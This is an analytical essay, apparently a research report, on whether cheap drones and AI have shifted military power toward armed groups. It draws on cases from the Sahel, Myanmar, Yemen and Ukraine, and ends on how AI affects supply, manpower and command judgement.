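The Houthi movement in Yemen, which Iran supplies, has for years sent long-range drones to fixed coordinates without a pilot. This counts as onboard guidance if the term covers any drone that navigates alone, but it needs only satellite positioning and a simple autopilot. Many consumer drones also hold their position in the wind, steady their cameras and fly home by themselves. This automation has probably done more than any other software to make air attack easier to take up, because it lets beginners fly. Engineers developed it for photographers, without frontier AI.

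Evidence for anything more advanced is weak. In July 2025 Sahara Media, an Arabic-language news site, reported that JNIM had benefited from AI that guides drones and overcomes jamming. The site was summarising Milnes and Lyammouri (2025), who describe JNIM's drone use as more frequent and more widespread than that of other armed groups in sub-Saharan Africa. A year later, a much more detailed study by Milnes credited the most precise attacks in the region to skilled pilots. FLA films show a drone's aim shifting as a target runs for cover. Either an automatic tracker or a good pilot could do this, and Milnes attributes it to operators. No group in the Sahel, Colombia or Mexico has been shown to use drones that recognise their own targets.

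Armed groups can also counter jamming more cheaply by controlling drones through an optical fibre, as the FLA already does. A group that can do this has less need for guidance software until cable length or a shortage of pilots becomes its main problem.

Press reports of drone "swarms" can mislead for a similar reason. NATO defines a swarm as a group of autonomous drones that communicate with one another in flight. Milnes uses the word for the Gao attack only in the looser sense of a large coordinated launch. The 25 drones came in two waves, so 18 pilots could have flown them, each controlling one drone at a time. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12, and satellite pictures taken the next day showed no major damage. Analysts quoted by Dutch Caribbean News described AI-enabled swarms as a likely next stage for armed groups rather than a current capability.

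AI therefore explains very little of the spread so far. Mexico's first large increase in drone attacks came in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, and most of the rest of the spread is explained by cheap commercial drones, smuggling and fighters teaching one another. The accounts of former Boko Haram members suggest that chatbots may have helped a little. AI will have a greater effect if guidance software becomes as cheap and common as the drones themselves.

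### Hiding and finding

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) dispute three common claims: that drones get through air defences and so favour attackers, that they make close combat unnecessary, and that they let weak actors overcome military inequality. If the last claim were true, they note, the old link between wealth and military power might weaken, and many states and non-state groups could wage large wars. Some writers call this prospect a new medievalism.

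Calcara and colleagues argue that air warfare has been a contest between hiding and finding since at least the 1960s. Modern air defences destroy almost anything they can find, so an attacker must avoid detection, jam the defender's sensors or destroy the defences first. Troops on the ground must also hide from whatever is overhead. Both tasks require skilled people and a range of equipment that a drone does not itself provide, so Calcara and colleagues expect drones to strengthen forces that are already capable. Their argument extends Biddle's earlier work on dispersal and concealment on land to air warfare.

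Calcara and colleagues examined three wars that many commentators treated as proof of a drone revolution: the fighting in western Libya in 2019 and 2020, the Syrian civil war, and the 2020 war in which Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. They found that results depended on air defences, electronic warfare and trained personnel, and concluded that an outside power can restore the balance in such a war by providing these to its ally.

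The three wars were useful choices because they were the best examples for the opposing view. But the study covers only large drones, which weigh more than 600 kilograms and fly for many hours at medium altitude. It barely discusses the drones costing a few hundred dollars that most armed groups use. *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues, 2023) again limits the claim to large drones, which it calls an evolution in warfare and not a revolution.

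Later events have mostly supported the argument that large drones depend on other costly and vulnerable equipment. A Lawfare article applies the argument to Ukraine and quotes a Ukrainian pilot who gave a large American drone a 90 per cent chance of being shot down near Russian air defences. In Mali, the FLA attacked the army's large drones through their ground control station.

Small drones are a harder test for the sceptics, since in the Sahel they reached even well-equipped bases. But Milnes found that defenders used an anti-drone system in only ten of the 245 incidents, so the record is weak evidence about whether drones favour attack over defence. Defenders at Gao, who did use a modern system, shot down many drones and suffered little damage. *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026) concludes that easier access to drones has given non-state groups an advantage. That may be true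 today, but the advantage could depend on how badly African armies have defended themselves.

Small drones have let hundreds of groups that could never have owned an aircraft attack from the air, so the claim that drones do not help weak actors fits them much less well. These groups have gained less than they would have from a real air force, and armies can imitate them. Horsey and colleagues credit drones with a key part in the Myanmar resistance's unprecedented successes, but also describe how the army reduced that advantage without eliminating it. CNAS similarly attributes the lack of a decisive edge in Ukraine to how quickly each side copied the other. The cost of entry has fallen, but there is much less evidence of a lasting change in who wins.

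Close combat has survived the spread of drones. In two attacks in the Sahel, drones supported fighters who still had to go in themselves. At Niamey, the men who broke into the air base came on motorcycles. Near Niono, in central Mali, JNIM opened an ambush with drones in September 2026 and then attacked on the ground, killing at least four Russians, according to local sources.

Calcara and colleagues are therefore right that survival still depends on hiding and finding, but finding has become cheaper. In Ukraine, cheap camera drones film the ground near the front almost constantly, and Watling and Reynolds attributed 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones. Rebels who depend on hiding may eventually lose more from cheap surveillance than they gain from cheap attack drones. Target-recognition software would speed up this shift, since it can search hours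 of video that no army has the staff to watch.

### From raids to government

Small drones have helped armed groups most with raids. In April 2025 JNIM killed five soldiers in its only known drone attack in Togo, a country where it holds no ground. A cartel can bomb a rival's village without sending gunmen along a guarded road. For attacks like these, a few people with a few drones can now do what once took a mortar crew or an assault party.

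Sustaining a campaign is harder, and fewer groups have done it. JNIM has kept up several attacks a month for almost two years, and Colombian groups have together carried out more. By contrast, the Mexican group La Nueva Familia Michoacana had 20 recorded incidents in 2024, 15 of them within 72 hours, and only two in 2025. A few days of attacks can therefore make a single cartel look like a major drone power in one year's statistics.

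Kidal and the rebel advances in Myanmar are the best evidence that drones can help a group take territory. In both cases the group already had fighters, commanders and local support. A group that advanced by attacking fixed bases must defend fixed positions of its own once it holds a town, against an army that also has drones.

Drones contribute least to governing. An armed group can use them to frighten villagers into paying protection money and to watch the roads for people trying to leave. But drones cannot settle a land dispute or run a clinic, and people who flee the bombing pay no taxes. In early 2025, more than 54,000 people left their homes in Colombia's Catatumbo region during an offensive by the National Liberation Army, a rebel group. Drone attacks were probably one reason some of them left. A movement that wants to govern the region would need many of them to return.

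## Keeping a force supplied against an adapting state

A group that takes a town with drones loses people, uses up drones and ammunition, and reveals its tactics to the army. To keep fighting, it has to replace its losses, pay its fighters, buy parts and adapt to whatever the army does next.

A large opening stock does not help for long. Suppose a group starts with 100 drones, loses 30 per cent of them each month and buys ten a month. After six months it has about 41, and the number eventually settles at 33, which is the monthly purchases divided by the loss rate. It would settle at 33 even if the group had started with 1,000. If the army's jammers then double the loss rate, the number settles at 17. If the price of a drone also doubles, so that the group can afford only five a month, it settles at eight. Each change alone would halve the force, and together they cut it by three quarters.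 The group can make its drones last by flying them less, but then it gets less use from them.

### Myanmar's early lead

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and violently suppressed the protests that followed. Its opponents then formed hundreds of new armed groups, known as People's Defence Forces. They joined a war that ethnic armed organisations in the borderlands had been fighting for decades. The new groups had wide public support but very few guns.

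The first reported drone attack by Myanmar's rebels came in December 2021, according to ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025). Young people from the cities learned about drones from YouTube tutorials and videos of the war in Ukraine, then shared their skills with the older ethnic armies, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025). Many of the rebels' drones were commercial models made for farming. The army had jets, helicopters and a few large Chinese drones. Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, argues that the army was slow to see the value of cheap drones because its air power was uncontested.

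The resistance exploited its lead in Operation 1027, which an alliance of three ethnic armies, the Three Brotherhood Alliance, began in northern Shan State on 27 October 2023. The alliance overran about 180 bases within a few weeks, according to the BBC's *Myanmar's army is taking back territory with relentless air strikes*. Arnold estimates that its drones dropped more than 20,000 bombs, while *Too Little, Too Late* (Abuza and Nyein Nyein Thant Aung, 2025) gives 25,000. Other groups then attacked in their own areas. By Arnold's count, the resistance took nearly a hundred towns in the first eight months of 2024.

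Drones only partly explain the offensive's success. The alliance had prepared for months, had its own artillery and captured more as it advanced, and the army was worn out after nearly three years of fighting. China also allowed the offensive. The BBC argues that China had enough influence over the border groups to prevent the attack but was frustrated by the online fraud centres in areas run by the junta's allies. AP's *Myanmar army shifts to offense as resistance weakens in bloody civil war* (2026) goes further, reporting that China initially supported the operation. The rebels' most successful campaign therefore depended on China's goodwill, which they later lost.

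### Jammers, export limits and bulk buying

The army copied its opponents. In early 2024 it set up a drone unit, which Russia, China and India helped train. In mid-2024 it bought a first batch of 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China. It also installed jammers at almost all its major bases and sent portable ones into the field.

Jammers hurt small groups most because these groups are slow to replace lost drones. ACLED reports that one group in the Sagaing region went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jamming. Su Mon Thant, who wrote the ACLED report, told DW that resistance groups try to get two drones in three months, while the army can order a thousand from China at once. At that rate, the Sagaing group would need more than ten months to replace its seven drones.

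In late 2024, at the junta's request, China began restricting exports of drones and other dual-use goods to Myanmar. The price the resistance paid for an agricultural drone rose from about $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250 by the spring of 2025. Myanmar's falling currency, inflation and closed border crossings contributed to the increase. Zachary Abuza, who studies the region's insurgencies, told DW that the restrictions had slowed the resistance's purchases but not stopped them.

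ACLED recorded more than 130 drone strike events by the resistance in January 2024, compared with five or six by the army. By February 2025 the army had overtaken the resistance, with nearly 50 events against fewer than 40. Export limits cannot explain the whole decline in resistance strikes, because it began in early 2024, many months before China imposed them. Jamming and the lull between the two phases of Operation 1027 are more likely causes of the early fall. The figures also leave out drone strikes during active fighting, which ACLED records as part of the battle. A group that moved its drones from isolated attacks to large battles would therefore appear to be using them less.

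Controlling drones through an optical fibre would have defeated the jammers, as it has in Ukraine and the Sahel. Arnold finds that Myanmar's resistance had not adopted this method even in 2025, while Narang (2025), a retired Indian brigadier, writes that it had. Both could be partly right if only a few well-funded groups adopted it. ACLED notes that the Kachin Independence Army, one of the stronger ethnic armies, can overcome jammers that stop smaller groups. The Centre on Armed Groups' *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar* attributes the resistance's lag to a lack of resources and to fragmented command, which made it difficult to turn local inventions into large operations. Fibre-optic control was public knowledge by then, so most groups' problem was paying for it and organising to use it.

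### What turned the war

In October 2025 Myanmar's army took three weeks to recapture Kyaukme, a town on the main trade road to China. Rebels had spent several months capturing the town the year before. The army retook neighbouring Hsipaw soon afterwards. By then it had many more drones, but it also had more soldiers and stronger Chinese backing, and was carrying out more air strikes.

The army's jets and helicopters had flown almost unopposed throughout the war, even while it was losing dozens of towns, so control of the air was not enough to hold them. But the number of air strikes rose sharply. ACLED counts 197 between January and May 2023, 640 in the same months of 2024 and 1,134 in 2025. A resistance official in Karenni State, quoted in BNI's *Junta regains lost territories after election*, said that air strikes caused his side the most trouble. ACLED's data suggest that the strikes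 also became more accurate, possibly because drones were finding the targets.

Some of the new air power was very simple, such as motorised paragliders. ACLED recorded two incidents involving them in 2024 and 353 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *How paragliding soldiers carrying bombs rain destruction on Myanmar’s villages* (2026). The paragliders work where people on the ground have almost nothing to shoot back with.

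The junta began conscription in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had more than 60,000 new recruits. Anthony Davis, a security analyst quoted in Al Jazeera's *Air raids, conscripts and China*, put the total at close to 150,000 by mid-2026. Their effect depends on the size of the army they joined. Arnold puts it at 350,000 personnel, but the researcher Ye Myo Hein estimated in 2023 that it had only about 150,000, of whom 70,000 were combat troops. If he was right, the first 60,000 recruits could have nearly doubled the number of soldiers available to fight. Many recruits had little training, and CFR cites a report that more than 2,000 soldiers, police and conscripts defected, surrendered or were captured in the first nine months of 2025, which is too few to cancel the gain.

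China's influence is clearest in Lashio, the largest city captured in the 2023–24 offensives. The Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army, one of the three Brotherhood groups, handed the city back in April 2025 after China pressured it by closing border gates and detaining rebel leaders. China also persuaded the United Wa State Army, the best-armed group in the region, to stop selling weapons and ammunition to the resistance, which contributed to shortages across the country. ISP-Myanmar's *Nine Percent of Lost Territories Recaptured by the MAF* (2026) attributes the recovery of three of the 22 towns the army had retaken by June 2026 to Chinese mediation and the other 19 to offensives. These figures understate China's role, because each ceasefire freed soldiers to attack elsewhere.

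The army could use its jets and drones anywhere in the country, but in late 2025 the Arakan Army still held nearly all of Rakhine State, in the west, according to ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar’s military capitalizes on foreign support*. Drones and bombing were not enough to recover ground everywhere. Chinese pressure is not a complete explanation either, because the army also retook towns near Thailand and later near India, where China has no border gate to close. Morgan Michaels of the International Institute for Strategic Studies thinks the army won by concentrating its forces in a few important places. Concentrating them required more soldiers and fewer opponents.

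Conscription and Chinese pressure therefore probably explain more of the recovery than drones do. Drones and jammers seem to have mattered most by stopping the resistance from repeating its massed attacks of 2023 and by killing defenders who had to stay in one place. ACLED's analyst told the BBC that drones had given the junta a decisive advantage, but she had earlier told DW that they might not reverse the course of the war.

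Drones played a limited part both times the town of Falam, near the Indian border, changed hands. When resistance fighters besieged the last army base there, the army left its jammers on, and the fighters took the base with small arms. They held the town for about a year, then abandoned it in April 2026 after a six-month army assault with hundreds of air strikes and roughly 1,000 troops. They told Al Jazeera that they left only because they had run out of bullets.

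### Myanmar in late 2026

By June 2026 the army had recovered 22 of the 101 towns it had lost, but only 9 per cent of the lost territory. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Junta’s Campaign to Recapture Resistance-Controlled Towns* gives a lower count, 17 of 104 by mid-May. On either count, the resistance still holds most of the towns it captured. It controlled about 38 per cent of the country at the end of 2025, according to ISP-Myanmar's *Regime Loses Control of an Estimated 38 Percent of Territory* (2026).

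The army has concentrated on towns along trade routes, which also carry the resistance's supplies and provide some of its income. In The Straits Times' *Myanmar military strikes central heartland to crush resistance* in late November 2026, Michaels described a campaign to cut armed groups' lines of communication and capture the places where they earn money. Earlier that month the army said it had captured a regional headquarters of the opposition's National Unity Government and ten other bases in the south. Business Standard's *Myanmar military captures key resistance headquarters, 10 opposition bases* notes that nobody had challenged the claim or been able to confirm it independently.

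The army is also still changing its methods. Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026) cites resistance officials who say the army turned to FPV drones south of Myawaddy on 7 November, after stray shells landed in Thailand and the Thai government protested. More accurate weapons let the army keep attacking an area where its shelling had caused diplomatic problems.

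The resistance can still carry out raids. On 10 September six drones attacked a military air base that shares a site with Mandalay's international airport. State media claimed that security forces had stopped all six, and there was no immediate evidence of damage, but the airport closed for two days, according to AP's *Myanmar resistance group says it hit a military air base*. From late August, Kachin-led forces repeatedly attacked a river convoy carrying troops and supplies to the town of Bhamo. AGC Communication News' *MYANMAR. La Giunta perde la superiorità aerea* relays reports that they destroyed or damaged much of the convoy. But ACLED's analyst sees a general shift from large coordinated offensives to defensive guerrilla warfare, and expects a long war of attrition. Drones helped hundreds of new groups enter the war, and most of the gains those groups and their allies made in 2024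 have so far survived, but they have largely lost the ability to make more.

### Groups with a state behind them

Some armed groups have kept advanced weapons through years of bombing. The Houthis, who control Yemen's capital and the areas where most Yemenis live, have fired missiles and long-range drones at Saudi Arabia, Israel and ships in the Red Sea. The United States bombed them for about seven weeks in the spring of 2025, but in July the Houthis sank two cargo ships within a few days. The same month, US Central Command announced that the Houthis' Yemeni opponents had seized about 750 tons of Iranian weapons bound for the group. UN investigators have reported that the Houthis assemble many of their weapons in Yemen, using Iranian designs and imported parts. Taxes and port fees help them pay their fighters.

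Hezbollah lost such a supply line in 2024. Iran had armed and paid the Lebanese movement for decades, and many of the weapons came through Syria. That autumn Israel killed most of Hezbollah's senior commanders and destroyed much of its arsenal. Syria's government fell in December, and within days Hezbollah's leader, Naim Qassem, acknowledged that the group had lost its supply route through the country. The institutions that Biddle credited for Hezbollah's performance in 2006 could train new fighters but could not make the missiles that Iran had supplied.

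The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), which have been at war with Sudan's army since April 2023, grew out of militias that the Sudanese government had armed. They have their own income from gold. The United Arab Emirates denies sending them weapons through Chad, but a UN panel of experts described the allegations as credible in January 2024. A year later the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the RSF's leader and on seven companies based in the Emirates that it linked to the group. The RSF lost the capital, Khartoum, in March 2025, but in October they captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur. Their supply networks help explain how they recovered from losing Khartoum. The army had foreign suppliers too, including Iran and Turkey.

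Whether this is non-state power depends on what each group could still do without its sponsor's help. The Houthis would keep their fighters, territory and tax revenue, and could probably go on making simpler drones, but they would struggle to replace their best missiles. The RSF would keep many of its recruits and some of its gold. In all three cases, the people and the organisation belong largely to the group, but the most advanced weapons are an indirect form of the state sponsor's power.

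Arming a group does not give a sponsor full control over it. Iran reportedly advised the Houthis against seizing Yemen's capital in 2014, but they seized it anyway. Still, a Houthi missile that originated in an Iranian factory is poor evidence that armed groups can now get advanced weapons without a state. Myanmar's resistance had no comparable sponsor, and the neighbour with the most influence over its supplies sided with the army.

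### Precise mass

Michael Horowitz, whose theory of military adoption appears above, uses the term "precise mass" for the combination of accuracy and large numbers that the weapons in all these wars offer. In *Battles of Precise Mass*, a 2024 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he argues that armed forces used to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate, expensive ones. Cheap sensors, commercial manufacturing and better software now let them have both accuracy and numbers. He expects this to help militant groups and smaller states as well as great powers.

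Suppose a missile costs two million dollars and has a 90 per cent chance of hitting its target. For the same money, an attacker could buy 40 drones at 50,000 dollars each. If each drone has a 10 per cent chance of hitting its target, four will hit on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 98.5 per cent. Each drone does less damage than the missile would, but the defender has to stop 40 drones instead of one missile. An attacker who can afford only two drones has a 19 per cent chance of hitting anything.

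Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told Reuters in November 2025 that Ukraine and Russia were each making about four million drones a year. Few armed groups can buy that many. The table compares Driscoll's figures with estimates for 2024, including a Russian total given by Vladimir Putin.

| Country | 2024 | November 2025, annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | about 2.2 million made | about 4 million made |
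| Russia | more than 1.5 million made | about 4 million made |
| United States | – | about 50,000 bought by the army |

These figures are rough and come from officials with reasons to impress an enemy or win a budget, and they count a small quadcopter the same as a long-range attack drone. The American figure covers purchases by one service, not national output. Driscoll wanted the army to buy at least a million drones within two to three years. Even so, the difference in scale is clear. At four million drones a year, Russia or Ukraine would take less than seven hours to make the first batch that Myanmar's army used to begin catching up.

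Both countries depend heavily on Chinese motors, batteries, cameras and electronics, although Ukraine has begun to make more of these parts itself. Driscoll thought China could probably make more than twice as many drones as either country. American companies are vulnerable too. When China imposed sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio in October 2024, the company lost its battery supplier and had to ration batteries to one per drone. Precise mass therefore lets China put pressure on both rebels and large states, though large states have more money and time to build their own factories.

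### Volunteers and the state in Ukraine

Ukraine is the main example of what could be called networked mobilisation, in which people outside the government raise money, make weapons and teach one another to use them. Come Back Alive, a charity founded in 2014, uses donations to buy equipment for the army. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, volunteers began assembling drones in flats and small workshops, and soldiers told them directly what worked. Some of these workshops grew into companies.

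The government then built on the network. It opened its own donation platform, United24, in May 2022 and started the Army of Drones programme two months later. In April 2025 it launched Brave1 Market, a website where military units can compare drones and other equipment and order them from the makers. Units that submit video proof of successful strikes earn points, which they can spend there. A unit can therefore get a new design without waiting for a central office to choose it, and makers soon learn which designs soldiers want.

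The state pays for most of this. Ukraine's defence ministry said it bought more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, about two thirds of the year's estimated output, and planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. The state also pays the soldiers who fly them, drafts their replacements and defends the cities where the workshops operate. Allied governments supply weapons and cover much of the state's other spending. Volunteers were most important in 2014 and 2022, when the army needed equipment faster than the ministry could buy it.

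Myanmar had a similar network without a recognised state to support it. Donors abroad paid for drones, young engineers built them with 3D printers, and specialist groups trained others. But the National Unity Government could not combine the many local units into larger formations, and ACLED notes that the resistance could not legally buy arms or receive direct military aid from other governments. The two wars differ in many other ways, especially in the foreign help each side received, but the comparison suggests that volunteers can raise a force quickly but need something like a state to sustain it for years.

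### What AI could change in supply

The main changes in Myanmar's war can be explained without frontier AI. AI is most likely to help in responding to countermeasures. With onboard guidance, a small group like the one in Sagaing might have kept using drones despite the jammers. But guidance requires a processor and a camera on every drone, which in most cases means importing more parts.

Faster programming could also shorten how long each side takes to respond to the other. Suppose an army changes its jammers every three months and a group needs two months to adapt. The group's drones then work well for one month in three. If AI cuts the group's response time to one month, they work well for two months in three. But if AI also lets the army change its jammers every month, the group never catches up. A state usually has more engineers to check the software and can collect data from more battles,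 while a small group may approve changes faster.

AI would help production less where parts are the bottleneck. If skilled labour makes up a fifth of a drone's cost, an AI system that did all of that work for free would cut the price of Myanmar's 6,250-dollar drone to 5,000 dollars, still well above the 3,000 dollars it cost before the restrictions and the currency's fall. A factory making millions of drones could gain more, because a small improvement in design, inspection or scheduling applies to every drone.

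An armed group can use a language model to translate catalogues, compare suppliers and handle correspondence that once required a trained buyer. Governments can use similar tools to search trade records for suspicious orders, and they see the shipments of thousands of companies, while a group sees only its own. China's most effective measures in Myanmar, such as shutting a border crossing, required no such analysis.

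AI could help armed groups raise money by writing appeals in many languages and answering donors. Videos of drone attacks brought in donations for new armed groups in Myanmar, but convincing fakes may make donors trust such footage less. Banks and governments can also use AI to look for payments to armed groups. A group that taxes a port or mine depends less on donors, but it has to hold the site, and Myanmar's army is now attacking such sites.

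Rich states and their clients therefore seem likely to gain the most from using AI in supply, because they already have the factories, parts and money that it makes more productive. A well-organised group with a secure source of parts could gain too, particularly against an army that is slow to change. Better software would make little difference to a group that has run out of ammunition, as the defenders of Falam had.

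## Fewer soldiers: replacing people in armed forces

Myanmar's army recovered partly because it could conscript more people than its opponents could. If machines did enough of a soldier's work, that advantage would shrink, and a government or group with few people could still field a large force. But machines have taken over much more of some kinds of soldiers' work than of others.

### What machines do in 2026

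Transport has changed the most. In Ukraine, small drones can hit almost anything that moves within about 20 kilometres of the front, so trucks stop short of it. Soldiers used to carry supplies the rest of the way, but ground robots, which are small remote-controlled vehicles on wheels or tracks, now make many of these trips. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to *112,000 missions since start of year* (2026). Some of this growth may come from better record-keeping, because units earn points for robot missions as they do for strikes. But *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026) reports that the number of units using robots also rose, from 117 to 230.

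*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that deliveries by the robots of the 3rd Assault Brigade, a heavy user, rose from 30 tons a month in January 2025 to 300 a year later. About 95 per cent of the brigade's robot missions carry supplies or evacuate casualties, and only 2 per cent involve combat. Many robots are lost, and one brigade told a manufacturer in late 2025 that it was losing two to five a day. In another case, the enemy destroyed six robots sent to fetch a wounded soldier who had been trapped for 33 days, and the seventh brought him out.

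So far, robots have saved more lives than labour. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) argues that they do not drastically reduce the number of personnel an army needs, because somebody still has to drive each one. But the driver survives when the enemy destroys the robot, which reduces the need for recruits over a long war. In 2024 Ukraine's General Staff used a model to estimate that robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30 per cent. With a 30 per cent cut, a unit of 1,000 that had been losing 50 people a month would need 420 replacements a year instead of 600, but it would still have 1,000 members. Robots therefore help more with sustaining a force than with mobilising one.

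Russia uses ground robots too, on a smaller scale. Bidochko reports at least 32 Russian models, of which at least 20 have confirmed use in combat. Australia's Lowy Institute describes a sharp increase in their use in the winter of 2025. Ukraine claims to have hit more than 4,000 Russian robots in 2026 and to have forced Russia to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs instead. But the General Staff's separate tally for the whole war since 2022 stood at 3,213 on 23 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The larger figure may include robots that were only damaged.

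Automation adds to maintenance work, which still depends on people. Mechanics near the front repair robots that have hit mines or sunk in mud, and units often modify them for local terrain. An army that replaces drivers with robots therefore needs more technicians. Software can help technicians find faults, but it cannot yet change a broken track in a field workshop.

In intelligence work, software can mark vehicles and positions in video. Ukraine's battle-management system, Delta, lets units track aerial, ground and naval drones in one place. People still question prisoners, recruit informants and judge whether a marked vehicle is a decoy.

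*‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a Ukrainian front line that machines increasingly hold. The Lowy Institute reports that Ukraine also carried out the first documented assault by robots alone in December 2024, and that the 3rd Assault Brigade said in July 2025 that Russian troops had surrendered to its drones and robots. RAND nevertheless expects robots mainly to support infantry, because broken ground stops their wheels and tracks, and jamming or terrain cuts the control link. Drones can stop an enemy from crossing a field, but they cannot search a cellar or guard prisoners for long. The supply figures are also evidence that people still occupy the front, since robots do not need food, water or stretchers.

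Policing a population is the hardest of these tasks to automate. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual treated 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 residents as a rough minimum, which means 200,000 for a country of ten million. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI to make surveillance much more extensive and accurate, which would let each officer watch more people. But people still have to make arrests, search houses and persuade neighbours to talk. Ukraine's robots mostly carry supplies along known routes, so their use isn't evidence that machines can do this work.

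### The people behind one drone

A drone has no crew on board but usually needs several people on the ground. Resilience Media, which covers defence technology, puts a typical FPV team at three to six people, including a pilot, navigator, technician and guards. According to a guest commentary from RUSI, the institute where Watling and Reynolds work, older, larger drones can need 150 to 200 people each, including maintenance and targeting crews.

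Suppose an army wants to keep one small surveillance drone above a road day and night. A team of four flies it and launches a fresh drone whenever a battery runs low. Each team works a twelve-hour shift, so two teams cover the day while two more rest, train or travel, which takes 16 people. Another four people repair drones, charge batteries, drive and teach new pilots, bringing the total to 20 people for one drone in the air. Now suppose software lets each team fly five drones at once, while each drone needs as much support as before.

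| | One drone | Five drones, flown separately | Five drones per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying teams | 16 | 80 | 16 |
| Support | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 100 | 36 |
| People per drone | 20 | 20 | 7.2 |

The software lets each team fly five times as many drones, but it raises the number of drones per person by a factor of only about 2.8. Each drone still needs at least four people, however many drones a team can fly, unless the army also automates the support work.

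Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* estimates that about 80,000 people work in Ukraine's drone programme and that 25,000 to 40,000 of them are active combat pilots, or roughly two to three people per pilot. The example has five people per pilot, assuming one pilot per team. That may be too high, although the 80,000 probably leaves out some drivers and guards who belong to other units.

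### One operator, several drones

Ukrainian companies and units have been trying to change this ratio for more than two years. Alex Fink, who runs the drone-software company Swarmer, told AFP that its system had been in combat since April 2024. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes the system's first reported success, in September 2025, when one operator controlled a scout drone and two bombers. Swarmer says it has since tested groups of up to 25 drones.

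Officials were more cautious in May 2026. In blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026), the head of the defence ministry's AI centre said that swarms were still in a test phase, and a deputy commander-in-chief said that the projects were not yet large-scale. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company adds autonomy to drones, called swarms "completely overrated". All these speakers have something to sell or defend, but the officials did not claim to have a working system, even though they had every reason to boast about one.

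Two later reports describe more modest arrangements. In August, *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that a Ukrainian unit called Lasar's Group had one pilot control all five bomber drones in a raid to save manpower. In November, *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) described cargo drones that take off one after another and fly themselves to a chosen point without satellite navigation. The operator takes over each drone only in the final minutes. The ministry says one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, but it does not say whether the battalion also received more drones or staff.

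Those final minutes limit how many drones one person can operate. If a flight lasts 30 minutes and the operator has to steer for the last five, one person can handle at most six drones, and only if they arrive in turn. To control more, the operator has to let the software finish the mission. In September 2026, Bidochko wrote that each additional drone still generally required another operator. She quotes the head of Ark Robotics, a maker of military robots, who estimated that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat were truly autonomous.

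### Cheap prediction and costly judgement

Command may be the task that frontier AI affects most. An influential argument about this, by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, predates the release of ChatGPT. A summary of it by Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, divides a decision into data about the situation, prediction from those data, judgement about what to do given one's goals and values, and action. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) argues that machine learning makes prediction easier and so makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, just as a fall in the price of printers increases demand for ink.

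Suppose software estimates the probability p that a vehicle is an enemy troop carrier and not a civilian bus. The commander puts the value of destroying a carrier at V and the harm of hitting a bus at C. Firing is worthwhile only if pV is greater than (1 − p)C, so p must exceed C / (V + C). If hitting a bus is nine times as bad as hitting a carrier is good, p must exceed 90 per cent. Better software gives a better estimate of p, but it does not determine how bad hitting the bus would be. The estimate also depends on the training data, so software trained on summer pictures may report 90 per cent in the snow and be right much less often.

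Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore do not expect armies with AI to perform better in every case. They expect military organisations to become more complex, as a Mind Matters summary notes, and opponents to attack each other's data and judgement. If they are right, an army that already keeps good records and has a clear chain of command should gain the most.

Experience in Ukraine is broadly consistent with this. Bidochko argues that robots are isolated tools unless a shared system such as Delta connects them. Matlack and Gill (2026) cite an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80 per cent of a drone mission's success. That estimate covers skill at the controls as well as judgement, so it is stronger evidence that people matter than it is for Goldfarb and Lindsay's explanation of why they matter.

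The AI agents of 2026 are a harder test of the argument because they do more than predict. An agent working on a military plan chooses which reports to read, which options to develop and which to drop, and each choice requires some judgement. A CSIS publication argued that the line between machine prediction and human judgement would blur in this way. An agent that considers forty plans and shows the commander three has already made much of the decision.

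Agents are better placed to apply priorities than to set them. A commander might decide that evacuating the wounded comes before delivering ammunition, and an agent could then apply that rule to a thousand requests a day. An army could manage with far fewer staff officers, while the few people who set the priorities would become more powerful. Goldfarb and Lindsay instead describe an outcome in which people in general matter more. Public evidence of agents doing such work in wartime is scarce, and weapons makers still keep people in charge of targets. Fink said his company could not yet trust the technology with even tactical decisions about which targets matter.

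Their point about data has held up better. An agent cannot plan resupply from records that nobody kept, or correct for a battalion commander who hides his losses. A disorganised group could rely on an agent for some judgements but would still have to give it accurate information.

### Who gains if people matter less

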